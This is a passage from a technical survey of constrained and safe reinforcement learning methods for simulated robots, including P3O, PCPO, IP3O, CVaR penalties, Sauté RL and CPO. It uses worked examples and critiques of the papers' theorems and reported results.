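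Liu and colleagues found t easier to tune than a multiplier's starting value and step size. Reward and cost both rose with t, so a designer can start with a large value and repeatedly halve the search range until the policy meets the cost limit. In three simulated tasks with ten runs each, their method earned more reward at a lower cost than CPO, although CPO converged faster.

### A penalty that starts at the limit

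Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that the logarithmic barrier needs a feasible policy to start from, which an untrained robot may not have. Their algorithm, P3O, uses a one-sided linear penalty instead:

κ × max(0, x)

The weight is zero below the limit and κ above it. The penalty therefore pushes an infeasible policy back toward the limit, while a feasible policy trains as if there were no constraint.

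This penalty is exact once κ is at least λ*, the value of the Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum. In the worked example, λ* is 2. With κ = 1, the best policy has a cost of 37.5, as it would with a fixed weight of 1. With κ = 2 or more, the best policy has a cost of exactly 25 and a return of 75. This works because exceeding the limit by some amount can raise the return above the constrained optimum by at most λ* times that amount, so when κ is at least λ*, the penalty cancels any gain. Policies within the limit incur no penalty, so they are still ranked by return.

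The flat side also helps where a single weight fails. The earlier robot could stay put at a cost of 0 or drive fast at a cost of 50 for a return of 100. At a weight of 2, every mixture of the two policies had the same score. With κ = 20, each extra percentage point of fast driving adds 1 point of return without penalty until the average cost reaches 25. Beyond that, it still adds 1 point of return but incurs a penalty of 10, so the half-and-half mixture is the single best choice.

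One reason not to make κ very large is that the effect of added cost on the objective changes abruptly at the limit. In the worked example, another unit of cost improves the objective by 2 points just below the limit of 25, but with κ = 20 it worsens the objective by 18 points just above the limit. The policy can then alternate between two very different updates.

The other reason is sampling error. The stored episodes come from the old policy, so the program estimates the new policy's cost in states that the new policy may rarely visit. For one constraint, Zhang and colleagues' bound on the resulting error is proportional to 1 + κ and to the square root of how far the policy has moved, so raising κ from 2 to 20 makes it seven times as large. P3O therefore clips the probability ratios for both reward and cost, as PPO does for reward alone.

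Nobody knows λ* in advance, so the paper offers two ways to choose κ. The program can raise κ by a constant factor at each step of the update, up to a ceiling. Or it can rescale the advantages so they have roughly the same spread in every task, which let Zhang and colleagues use a single fixed κ of 20. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses a rescaled version with a separate weight for each constraint. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) also builds on a linear penalty, which reduces to P3O's objective in one case, and changes the penalty's weight on a linear schedule during training.

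Zhang and colleagues tested P3O against several constrained methods over five runs. On a task in which the four-legged Ant must circle without leaving a narrow strip, P3O earned a reward of 253.9 with a safety cost of 46.2, against a limit of 50. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned 189.8 with a cost of 27.7. P3O's lead may come partly from using more of the permitted cost. On a task of collecting apples among bombs, P3O's average cost was 0.51, slightly over the limit of 0.5.

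Another test had separate limits for hazard zones and pillars. The robot met both limits when the loss included both costs, but when one was left out, that cost exceeded its limit. At the start of training, the robot broke the hazard limit but rarely hit a pillar because it moved too little to reach one. It became more likely to hit pillars as it learned to drive faster.

Zhang and colleagues present convergence to the exact limit as a strength, because the robot gives up no reward unnecessarily. It also leaves no safety margin. If a policy's true expected cost is exactly at the limit, ordinary variation will put about half of its measured average costs above the limit.

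### An extended barrier with a bonus near the limit

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the barrier's penalty for approaching the limit and makes the penalty usable beyond it. The paper's algorithm, PCPO, follows the logarithmic curve until x = −1/τ² and then continues in a straight line with slope τ. Because the penalty is finite everywhere, training can start from a policy that violates the constraint.

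Their default of τ = 20 puts the switch at x = −0.0025. The weight on cost is 0.05 at one unit below the limit, 0.5 at a tenth of a unit below, and 20 from the switch onward. In the worked example, the best policy has a cost of 24.975, so the barrier by itself produces almost no margin. A small τ doesn't help much either, because τ is also the maximum weight. At τ = 1, the weight never reaches 2, and the best policy exceeds the limit by 12.5.

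PCPO also adds an extra reward that applies only near the limit. Its size depends on the cost advantage divided by the remaining margin, so the same action has more effect when the margin is smaller. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, on its own it would reward dangerous and safe actions alike. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the extra reward only when the policy is moving toward lower cost. The extra reward also weakens their guarantee. For one constraint, the gap to the constrained optimum is at most 1/τ plus the largest possible extra reward, and raising τ shrinks only the 1/τ term.

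They tested PCPO on simulated robots with speed limits, using six runs per task. They set each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained policy. After training, they also tested the policies with ten new random seeds:

| Robot | Cost limit | Cost at the end of training | Cost with new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 239.5 | 252.5 |
| Walker2D | 333 | 313.3 | 331.7 |
| Ant | 465 | 448.5 | 465.9 |
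| HalfCheetah | 450 | 431.8 | 443.4 |

The margins at the end of training were 4% to 6% of the limit. With new seeds, most of that margin disappeared, and two robots exceeded the limit by less than the measurement uncertainty. A margin in the training runs therefore does not reliably keep robots within the limit on new seeds.

PCPO's clearer benefit was stability. On HalfCheetah, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had an average cost of 515, with a 95% confidence interval of ±294. PCPO's interval was ±16, and its return was also higher, at 3,747 against 3,303. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Yang and colleagues tuned the strength of the bonus for each setting after finding that the best value varied between tasks and even between random seeds.

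### An incentive that levels off

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey's paper, the source of the earlier example of the robot at the pond, proposes Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (IP3O), an algorithm that rewards keeping cost below the limit but caps the total reward for doing so.

The simplest way to reward low cost would be a leaky linear function, which has one slope above the limit and a gentler one below it. Hazra and colleagues reject this because the reward keeps growing as the policy's cost falls further below the limit. In the worked example, if the slope is 20 above the limit and 15% of that, or 3, below it, the leaky part acts as a fixed weight of 3, and the best policy has a cost of 12.5 and a return of 43.75. If the lower slope is 4, the robot avoids the hazard by standing still and never reaches its goal.

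IP3O uses the continuously differentiable exponential linear unit, or CELU, a function that comes from neural network design:

CELU(x) = x if x is zero or positive

CELU(x) = α × (exp(x/α) − 1) if x is negative

Far below the limit, the exponential term approaches zero and the function levels off at −α. The program multiplies CELU by a penalty factor η, so the reward for staying below the limit cannot exceed ηα, which is 10 points with the paper's η = 20 and α = 0.5. The policy already receives 8.6 points at one unit below the limit, so going much further adds little reward. Standing still would earn the full 10 points but lose 75 points of return.

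Hazra and colleagues chose CELU over the ordinary exponential linear unit, whose slope jumps at x = 0 unless α is 1. CELU's slope is exp(x/α) below the limit and 1 above it, so it doesn't jump at x = 0, whatever the value of α.

The table below gives the weight each method puts on cost at different distances from the limit, along with the best policy in the worked example. The multiplier is at its final value of 2.

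| Method | x = −10 | x = −1 | x = −0.1 | x = +1 | Best cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, λ = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 75 |
| Logarithmic barrier, t = 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | undefined | 24.51 | 74.01 |
| P3O, κ = 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 75 |
| PCPO's barrier, τ = 20 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 | 24.98 | 74.95 |
| IP3O, η = 20, α = 0.5 | almost 0 | 2.7 | 16.4 | 20 | 23.87 | 72.69 |

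### Whether earlier methods wait for a violation

Hazra and colleagues motivate IP3O by claiming that earlier penalty methods, including the logarithmic barrier and P3O, act only after the policy has broken a constraint. The table supports this for P3O, whose weight is zero until the policy reaches the limit.

The logarithmic barrier acts only while the policy is feasible and is undefined after a violation. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues gave a robot a loose limit of one bomb per episode. The untrained policy already collected about 0.8 bombs per episode. After training with the barrier, it collected about 0.25, while with CPO the number rose to about 1. The experiment doesn't isolate the barrier's effect, but the barrier did give the policy some incentive to collect fewer bombs throughout training.

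The misunderstanding may come from how Liu and colleagues introduce their method. They start from an ideal penalty that is zero for every feasible policy and infinite for every other, then approximate it smoothly with a logarithm. The description of a penalty that applies only when a constraint is violated fits the ideal function, not the approximation.

Yang and colleagues make a similar claim about Lagrangian methods, with a diagram in which the penalty is zero whenever the policy meets its constraint. That is true only if the multiplier, λ, is zero. If λ is 2, each extra unit of cost adds 2 points to the penalty, whether the current cost is below or above the limit. Their own proof uses this constant slope, writing the penalty as λ times the gap between the cost and the limit.

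The conclusion of the same proof is that PCPO accumulates fewer violations than any Lagrangian method, and that the gap grows without limit as training continues. The proof compares lower bounds on how much each method improves its own objective at each update. A higher lower bound doesn't show that the actual improvement is larger, let alone that the cost is lower. The experiments are better evidence for PCPO than this argument.

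A multiplier's main weakness is that it adjusts late, so it can be much too small when the policy reaches the limit. IP3O's weight depends directly on x, so it rises in the same update as the estimated cost.

### The losses and the training loop

IP3O minimises the sum of a reward loss and a cost loss that has passed through CELU:

L = L_R + η × CELU(L_C)

The reward loss L_R is PPO's, with a minus sign because training minimises it. The cost loss L_C estimates x for the new policy. It starts with the measured gap J_C − d and adds the change in cost that the new action probabilities should cause:

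L_C = (average of r × A_C) / (1 − γ) + (J_C − d)

Here r is PPO's probability ratio, A_C is the cost advantage, and γ is the discount factor. With several constraints, each has its own cost loss and CELU term.

Training follows PPO, but adds a second value network for cost and uses the combined loss instead of the reward loss alone. The program updates the policy repeatedly on each batch, stopping after a set number of updates or when the policy has moved too far from the one that collected the data. The experiments used 500 batches of 5,000 time steps each.

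CELU acts on the batch average, so it gives every cost advantage in the batch the same weight. In the vase example, swinging wide is better when the weight is above 2. With η = 20 and α = 0.5, this happens once the robot's expected cost rises above about 23.85. At a cost of 24 the weight is 2.7, so swinging wide is better, but at a cost of 20 the weight is less than 0.001 and the robot learns to pass close again.

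The formulas in the IP3O paper appear to contain slips. The algorithm adds the gradient of the loss, although minimising a loss requires subtracting it. The clipping rule for reward takes the lower of the capped and uncapped ratios, then multiplies by the advantage. PPO multiplies first, so it can correct a bad action whose probability has risen by mistake. With an advantage of −2 and a ratio of 1.5, PPO uses the uncapped value of −3. The printed rule gives 1.2 × −2 = −2.4, which no longer changes with the ratio and so can't correct the mistake. The cost rule has a similar problem, which removes the cap for actions that lower cost. P3O's formulas apply the cap in the usual order, and a working implementation of IP3O presumably does too.

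### What the margin costs

With η = 20 and α = 0.5, IP3O's best policy in the worked example gives up 2.3 points of return to lower its cost by 1.13. That is about 2 points of return per unit of cost, the same rate that λ* measures. The incentive doesn't reduce the return lost per unit, but it leads the policy to keep its cost a little below the limit.

A good approximation for the size of the margin is

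margin ≈ α × ln(η/λ*)

Doubling α roughly doubles the margin. Raising η has a much weaker effect because it enters through a logarithm. At α = 0.5, increasing η from 20 to 100 widens the margin only from 1.13 to 1.92. The main requirement is that η exceed λ*. At η = 1, the incentive is too weak, and the best policy has a cost of 37.5.

Under the formula, the margin also shrinks when safety requires giving up more reward. If every reward in the example doubled, λ* would be 4 and the margin would fall from 1.13 to about 0.79. A designer might prefer a margin that grows, or at least stays the same.

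Running P3O with a limit of 23.87 would be a simpler way to get the same final policy. The two are in theory interchangeable here, so IP3O's advantage has to come from how the weight changes during training. IP3O's objective improves by 1.4 points per extra unit of cost when the policy is half a unit below the best policy's cost, and worsens by 3.6 points per extra unit when it is half a unit above. For P3O, the rates are about 2 and 18, and the change between them is abrupt. IP3O's gentler slope should make it easier for the policy to settle.

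Noise may hide much of this difference. When α is 0.5, nearly all of IP3O's transition occurs within two units of the limit. In the navigation tasks, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a batch of 5,000 steps contains only five episodes. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, the average of five has a standard error of about 9. The estimated gap would then often jump from one side of the transition to the other, so IP3O's effect on the update would change almost as abruptly as P3O's.

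A setting of 20 in one program is not equivalent to 20 in another, because the programs may scale return and cost differently. The worked example and P3O's formulas measure both on the same scale. IP3O's printed cost loss divides the cost advantage by 1 − γ, but its reward loss doesn't divide the reward advantage. At γ = 0.99 this makes cost count 100 times as much, so η = 20 acts like 2,000. In the worked example, the best cost would then be 21.6 and the return 67.8. PCPO's formulas have the same mismatch, which would widen the margin from its barrier from 0.025 to 2.3. Rescaling the advantages would change these figures again.

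### Why the equivalence theorem fails

The worked example contradicts IP3O's Theorem 1, which states that if η is at least λ*, the policy that training converges to also solves the original constrained problem. In the example, λ* is 2 and η is 20, but the policy that minimises IP3O's loss has a return of 72.7, while the constrained optimum has 75.

The error is in the part of the proof that deals with policies below the limit. It needs the inequality

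η × CELU(x) ≥ λ* × x

for every negative x. At x = −1 the left side is 20 × (−0.432) = −8.65 and the right side is −2, so the inequality is false. The proof justifies this step by noting that CELU never falls below −α. That is true, but it makes the inequality hold only far from the limit, at margins of about 5 or more in this example. Closer in, the incentive is larger than the multiplier allows for, and the policy gains by moving away from the constrained optimum. If η is exactly λ*, the inequality holds everywhere and the margin disappears.

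The similar theorem for P3O avoids the problem because P3O's penalty is zero for every feasible policy. A function that rewards extra safety below the limit changes the ranking of feasible policies, as Hazra and colleagues intend, so it can't also leave the constrained optimum unchanged for every large η.

Part of the theorem still holds. Above the limit, IP3O's penalty is the same as P3O's, so if η exceeds λ*, no infeasible policy can do better than the constrained optimum, and the best policy is therefore feasible. The incentive adds at most ηα in total, so this policy can lose at most that much return. In the worked example, the maximum loss is 10 points and the actual loss is 2.3.

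The paper's own Theorem 2 already allows for some loss. It bounds the error by terms for the difference between the old and new policies, as in P3O, plus

η × |α × log(h)|

for each constraint. The number h defines a cutoff below which the program ignores the incentive. With h = 0.01 the extra term is about 46 points. It remains even if the policy doesn't move at all and the estimates are perfect, so it is hard to reconcile with a theorem that promises the exact constrained optimum.

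Another practical problem is that this bound grows as h shrinks and is infinite without a cutoff. Hazra and colleagues say they didn't need the cutoff in practice, so Theorem 2 gives no finite guarantee for the version they tested. The limit of ηα does apply to that version when return and cost are on the same scale, but only to the exact minimum of the loss.

### Results on three groups of tasks

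Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O with a cost limit of 25 on three collections of simulated tasks, each with its own α. The last two columns show the effect of the same α in the worked example.

| Tasks | α | Best cost in the worked example | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium: goals and buttons | 0.1 | 24.77 | 74.54 |
| Speed-limited running and swimming | 0.5 | 23.87 | 72.69 |
| Bullet Safety Gym: circling, reaching and similar | 1.0 | 22.78 | 70.37 |

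The comparison methods included ordinary PPO, PPO with a multiplier, PID control of the multiplier, CPO, the logarithmic barrier and P3O. They also included projection-based CPO, FOCOPS and CUP, which first look for a better policy and then bring it back toward the permitted set or fit the network to it. All the comparison implementations came from the OmniSafe library. The paper presents its main results as learning curves.

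On the speed-limited tasks, IP3O stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the other methods that did so. FOCOPS and projection-based CPO earned more on Ant and HalfCheetah but had trouble finding a policy that met the limit. The logarithmic barrier and P3O earned less reward, which Hazra and colleagues attribute to the sharp change in gradient near the limit. That explanation is plausible for both methods, but the experiments don't test it separately.

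On the Bullet tasks, which use a ball and a small car, IP3O had the best record of staying within the limit. It exceeded the limit only on a task in which the car must reach a goal, and by a negligible amount. Its rewards were slightly lower than some competitors', as expected with the largest of the three margins.

The navigation results are less favourable. Projection-based CPO and the logarithmic barrier earned more than IP3O but didn't produce safe policies. IP3O itself frequently broke the limit, which the paper attributes to its low α of 0.1. In return it earned much more reward, especially in the goal tasks. Its total violations on these tasks were slightly higher than those of the best competing method. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that IP3O consistently kept within the constraints better than the other methods in the same experiments.

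In theory, an α of 0.1 should still give a feasible policy, and in the worked example that policy's cost is 0.23 below the limit. That margin leaves little room for error in the cost estimate or the update. The violations therefore probably reflect imperfect training rather than an objective that favors exceeding the limit.

An experiment on HalfCheetah and Humanoid supports the same conclusion. With α = 0.1, the robots earned more reward but often exceeded the cost limit. With α = 0.5, they stayed within it and still earned a reasonable reward, and larger values did not make them significantly safer. Hazra and colleagues also varied the cost limit on the easier goal task with the Point and Car robots, and found that IP3O could learn policies to match a range of limits.

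They also trained groups of ten simulated cars to share an intersection and a parking lot. The cars' combined reward was comparable to that of cars trained with multi-agent versions of PPO and P3O. Crashing or leaving the road ends a car's run and so reduces its reward, but the comparison covers only reward, not violations, so it is weak evidence of whether the incentive made the cars safer.

IP3O was not compared with P3O at a slightly lower limit. IP3O's objective included a safety margin, while P3O's targeted the limit itself, so some difference in violations would appear even if the smooth transition had no effect on training. The designer also chose a different α for each group of tasks, which is a form of tuning. To separate the effect of the smooth transition from that of the margin, an experiment would have to lower P3O's limit by the same margin, tune both methods equally, and compare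 how often each exceeded the original limit of 25.

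## Rare, severe and step-by-step violations

Incentives based on expected cost share the cost limit's weakness of ignoring how cost is spread across episodes. Suppose policy A has a cost of 25 in every episode, while policy B has no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 500 in the other 5%. Both have an expected cost of 25, so these incentives don't distinguish between them.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
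|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |
| Episodes with a cost above 25 | 0% | 5% |

With a cost limit of 25, policies A and B both leave a Lagrange multiplier unchanged, and P3O and IP3O penalize them equally. If B earns one more point of reward than A, training favors B.

### Penalising the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes. The designer chooses the share of episodes to count, ε, and requires their average cost to stay within the limit d. Policy B has a CVaR of 500 at ε = 5% but only 250 at ε = 10%, because half of its worst tenth of episodes cost nothing. Papers differ on whether the symbol for the level means the share of episodes inside the tail or outside it, and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both conventions within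 a few lines.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, give a standard formula that shows how CVaR changes the policy update:

CVaR = minimum over η of [η + (1/ε) × average of max(0, C − η)]

C is the cost of an episode, and the best η is the cost at which the worst episodes begin. With η fixed, only the cost above η counts, and it is multiplied by 1/ε. At ε = 5% and η = 25, an accident with a cost of 500 adds 20 × 475 = 9,500, and an episode with a cost of 20 adds nothing.

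Many algorithms instead train a cost critic that predicts a distribution. For each action, the critic might output 16 equally likely values of the future cost, and the algorithm penalises the average of the highest four. Suppose the critic predicts fifteen zeros and one 40 for passing close to the vase, and 3 every time for swinging wide. Passing close has the lower ordinary average, 2.5 compared with 3, but its highest four values average 10, so the penalty favours swinging wide.

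A simpler critic predicts only the mean and variance of the costs and assumes they follow a bell curve. Policy B's costs have a standard deviation of 109, so this method estimates its CVaR at about 250, half the true figure. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that the assumption can fail when the cost distribution has several peaks or a long tail.

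Even a perfect distributional critic may miss the tail of the cost distribution over whole episodes, because it predicts costs from one state at a time. If B has accidents always and only when the robot starts in one particular corner, the future cost from each starting state is certain. The critic's tail estimate for each starting state then equals its average estimate, so across all starting states the penalty is again based on the average cost of 25.

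If a policy's true CVaR is at most d, at most a share ε of episodes can exceed d. Training with a multiplier reaches such a policy only at the exact optimum, and a CVaR estimate from a critic or a batch of episodes doesn't guarantee this limit.

### Limits on the probability of failure

A designer can also limit how often an episode's cost exceeds a threshold:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

The simplest method replaces an episode's total cost with 1 if it exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of a violation, so any CMDP method can be applied with ε as the cost limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the same approach for catastrophic states, with a total cost of 1 if the robot ever enters one.

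This kind of limit ignores severity. Policy B satisfies a 5% limit at ℓ = 25 and would still satisfy it if each accident had a cost of 5,000. The limit also provides little information for the update, since most episodes give a cost of 0 and the rest give a single 1 that the program must trace back to earlier actions.

Tangri and Calliess avoid the sparse signal by using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, which every episode helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees the probability limit if μ ≤ ℓ and

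(1/ε − 1) × σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

With ℓ = 25, μ = 10 and ε = 5%, σ can be at most 3.4. If costs followed a normal distribution, σ could be as high as 9.1. Because the method makes no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution, it rejects many acceptable policies.

To control the variance, the program also trains on the square of the episode's total cost. The first unit of cost adds 1 to the square, while the eleventh adds 21. The update therefore penalises further violations more heavily in episodes that have already accumulated a high cost, so the policy's inputs must include the accumulated cost. Tangri and Calliess report that only their method met the limit reliably in all three test environments. Their theory bounds how far an update can overshoot, but it assumes exact estimates of advantages and costs, and they state that no update guarantees the original probability limit.

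*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) adds a check after training that accepts a policy only if the upper confidence bound on its violation probability is within the limit, and otherwise returns "unresolved". At 95% confidence, an exact test needs at least 299 episodes in a row without a violation for a limit of 1%, and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%.

### A safety budget in the observations

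*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) requires every episode to keep its total cost within a limit, d. It adds the remaining safety budget to the robot's observations. The budget starts at 1, and each unit of cost lowers it by 1/d. Once the budget falls below zero, the program replaces the task reward with a penalty of n points per step.

The same action can now have a different advantage depending on how much of the budget is left. With 20 units left, a shortcut with a likely cost of 3 may stay within the budget. With 2 units left, the same shortcut leads to the penalty, so the policy learns to take the detour. The program doesn't have to estimate the tail, but the robot must be able to measure its own cost while in use. The designer sets d and n.

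The guarantee holds only for the exact optimum with an infinite penalty, and only if some policy can always stay within the budget. With a finite penalty, a shortcut that gains 1 point and has a 0.1% chance of breaking the budget is worthwhile unless the total penalty exceeds 1,000 points. Sootla and colleagues found that, on a double pendulum, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes far over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased that number again.

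Five policies were trained with each method, and each policy was tested on 100 episodes. On the double pendulum, CPO and TRPO with a multiplier met the limit on average by performing the task well from some starting positions and staying safe when starting from others. TRPO with the budget in its observations had the best overall results. Removing the budget from the observations but keeping the penalty made the policy too cautious, so it left part of its budget unused.

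In Safety Gym, a few episodes still exceeded the budget. In most episodes the robot earned as much return as with a multiplier, but in a few it largely gave up the task to stay safe, which lowered the average return.

One policy can also work under several limits. Sootla and colleagues drew a new budget between 5 and 100 for each training episode. At budgets of 40 and 80, the resulting policy had fewer extreme episodes than one trained only at 60. The method doesn't prevent violations during training, but *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes reducing them by changing the starting budget on a schedule.

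### A multiplier for each state

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* sets a limit on F(x), the discounted future cost from each state x. Its method, ALaM, uses one network to predict F and another for the multiplier λ(x). The effective weight on cost in the policy update is

max(0, λ(x) + ρ × F(x))

where ρ sets how strongly the weight responds to the current prediction. The program then trains the multiplier network to output this weight as its new λ(x).

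In theory F should be zero everywhere, but costs are never negative, so F can't fall below zero and the multipliers could never fall. The experiments therefore allow a tolerance of 0.1 and use F − 0.1 in the formula. Suppose ρ = 2. Near the vase, with λ = 1 and F = 0.4, the weight rises to 1.6. On open floor, with λ = 0.1 and F = 0, it drops to zero, whereas a single multiplier would give both places the same weight.

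The tolerance is still a limit on an average. With a discount factor of 0.99, it allows a 10% chance of one unsafe step right away, or one unsafe step that is certain to happen about 230 steps later.

Earlier multiplier networks adjusted their parameters directly in response to violations, so raising the multiplier at one state also changed it at similar states, including safe ones. Training the network toward a calculated target reduced this problem. In an ablation, direct adjustment gave larger swings in training and worse results. In one goal task, the learned multipliers made physical sense. As the robot's speed increased, they rose around obstacles, because a faster robot needs more room to brake, and fell inside them, because it leaves sooner.

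ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost among eight methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five runs each. The proof that it finds the best feasible policy assumes that the networks are exact, that return is concave in the policy, and that future cost is convex in the policy. Neural network policies generally don't meet these conditions.

### Whether these methods control the tail

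Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran 100 test episodes per policy and measured the average cost of the worst 10%. They first tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average cost of the worst episodes ranged from 110 to 455. On the easier goal task, CPO's average cost across all episodes was 19, which is within the limit, but its worst episodes averaged 139.

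They then tried four remedies on that task with the Point robot: a critic that predicts whether the robot can stay safe from a given state, including versions with a multiplier for each state; a safety budget added to the observations; a multiplier based on the worst recent episodes; and a distributional cost critic. None brought the tail within the limit. As the penalties grew, returns fell toward zero while the tail stayed above about 130. Each configuration was run only once, but the results were strikingly consistent across very different methods.

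Sootla and colleagues' better results in Safety Gym may be partly due to an easier cost limit, since they set it at the average cost of ordinary TRPO. ALaM's success on similar navigation tasks doesn't contradict these findings either, because its paper reports average costs, not the tails of the cost distribution.

Tetteh and Fleming also built OQ-SAC, which extends soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience. OQ-SAC adds a distributional cost critic and steers exploration toward actions that might earn more reward at less risk. The table compares OQ-SAC with a version of SAC that uses an ordinary multiplier; "tail" is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes.

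| Task | OQ-SAC: return | Average cost | Tail | SAC with multiplier: return | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant, speed limit | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2D, speed limit | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| Point, harder goal task | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| Point, buttons | 1.2 | 99 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
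| Car, buttons | −0.7 | 88 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| Point, pushing a box | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

The good results on speed-limited tasks don't depend on the tail penalty. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a version that penalised average cost was also safe in every run. Lowering the target can work too. In a single run on HalfCheetah with a training limit of 10, ordinary SAC with a multiplier reached a tail of 0, although its return was 1,693.

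The difference between the two kinds of task seems to depend on whether the robot can regularly succeed while staying safe. In a further test, OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in every HalfCheetah episode but in only 7% of button episodes. Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in the goal task. The tail cost rose from 41 with 1 hazard to 82 with 4, 177 with 8 and 397 with 16, but the result for 2 hazards broke the pattern, and each setting was run only once.

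### Learning from events that rarely happen

In 77% of five-episode batches, policy B has no accidents and the measured cost is 0. In the others, the measured cost is at least 100. A multiplier therefore falls after most batches and jumps after the others, even if the policy hasn't changed. A stricter tail measure makes these swings worse because it uses fewer episodes.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in training, then reweights the results to correct for this. Estimating a failure probability of 0.1% to within 10% of its value takes about 100,000 ordinary episodes. If a modified simulator makes every kind of failure 100 times as likely, about 900 episodes are enough, with each failure counted as one hundredth of a failure. The designer must know how much the modification changed each failure's probability, which is seldom possible outside a simulator.

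Tetteh and Fleming used a simpler version for their distributional critics, drawing a quarter of each training batch from the 10% of stored steps with the highest costs. This replays known accidents but can't reveal new ones. Unless weights correct for this oversampling, it can also make the critic overestimate the risk of actions that only sometimes cause harm.

Designers can cause failures on purpose in simulation, for example by starting episodes close to obstacles or changing friction and mass. The policy then learns from accidents the designers thought to simulate, but the real robot may fail in other ways.

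Penalties for near misses, such as CBF-RL's barrier penalty, give the program data more often than accidents do. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, trained a two-armed PR2 robot to swirl a cup without spilling, using a penalty that grew with the square of the cup's tilt. Penalizing near misses helps only if they have the same causes as the accidents. For example, a penalty for passing close to people does little to prevent collisions caused by sensor failures.

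Held and colleagues also limited the harm from failures that training hadn't yet removed. Expected damage is at most the probability of unsafe behaviour times the greatest damage it can do, and they assumed that this damage is proportional to the motors' torque. After each update, the program therefore set

torque limit = damage limit / predicted rate of unsafe behaviour

With a damage limit of 0.5, a predicted rate of 50% allows a torque of 1 newton metre and a rate of 25% allows 2. The prediction includes a margin for the effects of the latest policy update and of a higher torque limit. In five physical tests of about eight minutes each, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds, compared with 18.2 without torque limits.

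### When an average is the right measure

Spilled almonds, energy use and gradual wear all add up, so an average is a sensible measure of them. If cost measures motor wear, policies A and B both accumulate about 25,000 units of wear over 1,000 episodes. B's total varies by about 14% (one standard deviation) over 1,000 episodes, but only about 4% over 10,000. A tail penalty would give up reward to smooth out differences that hardly affect when the motor needs replacing.

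A limit on the average rate of violations can also suit a large fleet. Held and colleagues give the example of limiting self-driving cars to fewer than 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles.

The average is not enough when a single episode can do harm that later episodes can't offset. If cost measures energy and the robot's battery holds 300 units, the robot always gets home under policy A but runs out of power in one episode out of twenty under policy B.

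## Constraining each update, and how the methods compare

Penalties and multipliers steer the update by changing an action's score. A second family of methods leaves the reward unchanged and restricts which policies the next update can produce. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is a baseline in many of the experiments above.

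### How CPO chooses a step

CPO extends TRPO, PPO's predecessor. TRPO lets each update move the policy only within a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current policy in which estimates from its stored episodes are still fairly accurate. CPO adds the cost limit and looks for the change in parameters, Δ, that solves

maximise g·Δ

subject to J_C − d + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here g is the gradient of the return and b is the gradient of the cost, so g·Δ and b·Δ are the predicted changes in return and cost. The matrix H measures how much each change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities, and δ sets the size of the trust region.

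Suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising the first by 1 makes the robot faster, which adds 4 points of return and 5 units of cost. Raising the second by 1 makes it steer more smoothly, which adds 3 points and no cost. The trust region allows a step of length 1.

Without a cost limit, the best step raises speed by 0.8 and steering by 0.6, which adds 5 points of return and 4 units of cost. The current cost is 23, so this step would bring it to 27, over the limit of 25. CPO instead raises speed by 0.4 and steering by 0.92, which brings the predicted cost to exactly 25 and still adds 4.35 points of return.

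| Current cost | Predicted cost after the step | Change in return | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | +5.00 | 0 |
| 23 | 25 | +4.35 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 25 | +3.00 | 0.80 |
| 27 | 25 | +1.15 | 1.06 |
| 29 | 25 | −1.40 | 1.60 |
| 32 | 27 | −4.00 | none |

If the robot's cost is 32, it has to fall by 7, but a step of the maximum length, 1, can lower it by at most 5. CPO therefore ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest.

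### A multiplier that lasts for one update

The last column of the table comes from the solution itself. When a feasible step exists and the trust region limits its size, the answer has the form

Δ = (1/μ) × H⁻¹(g − λb)

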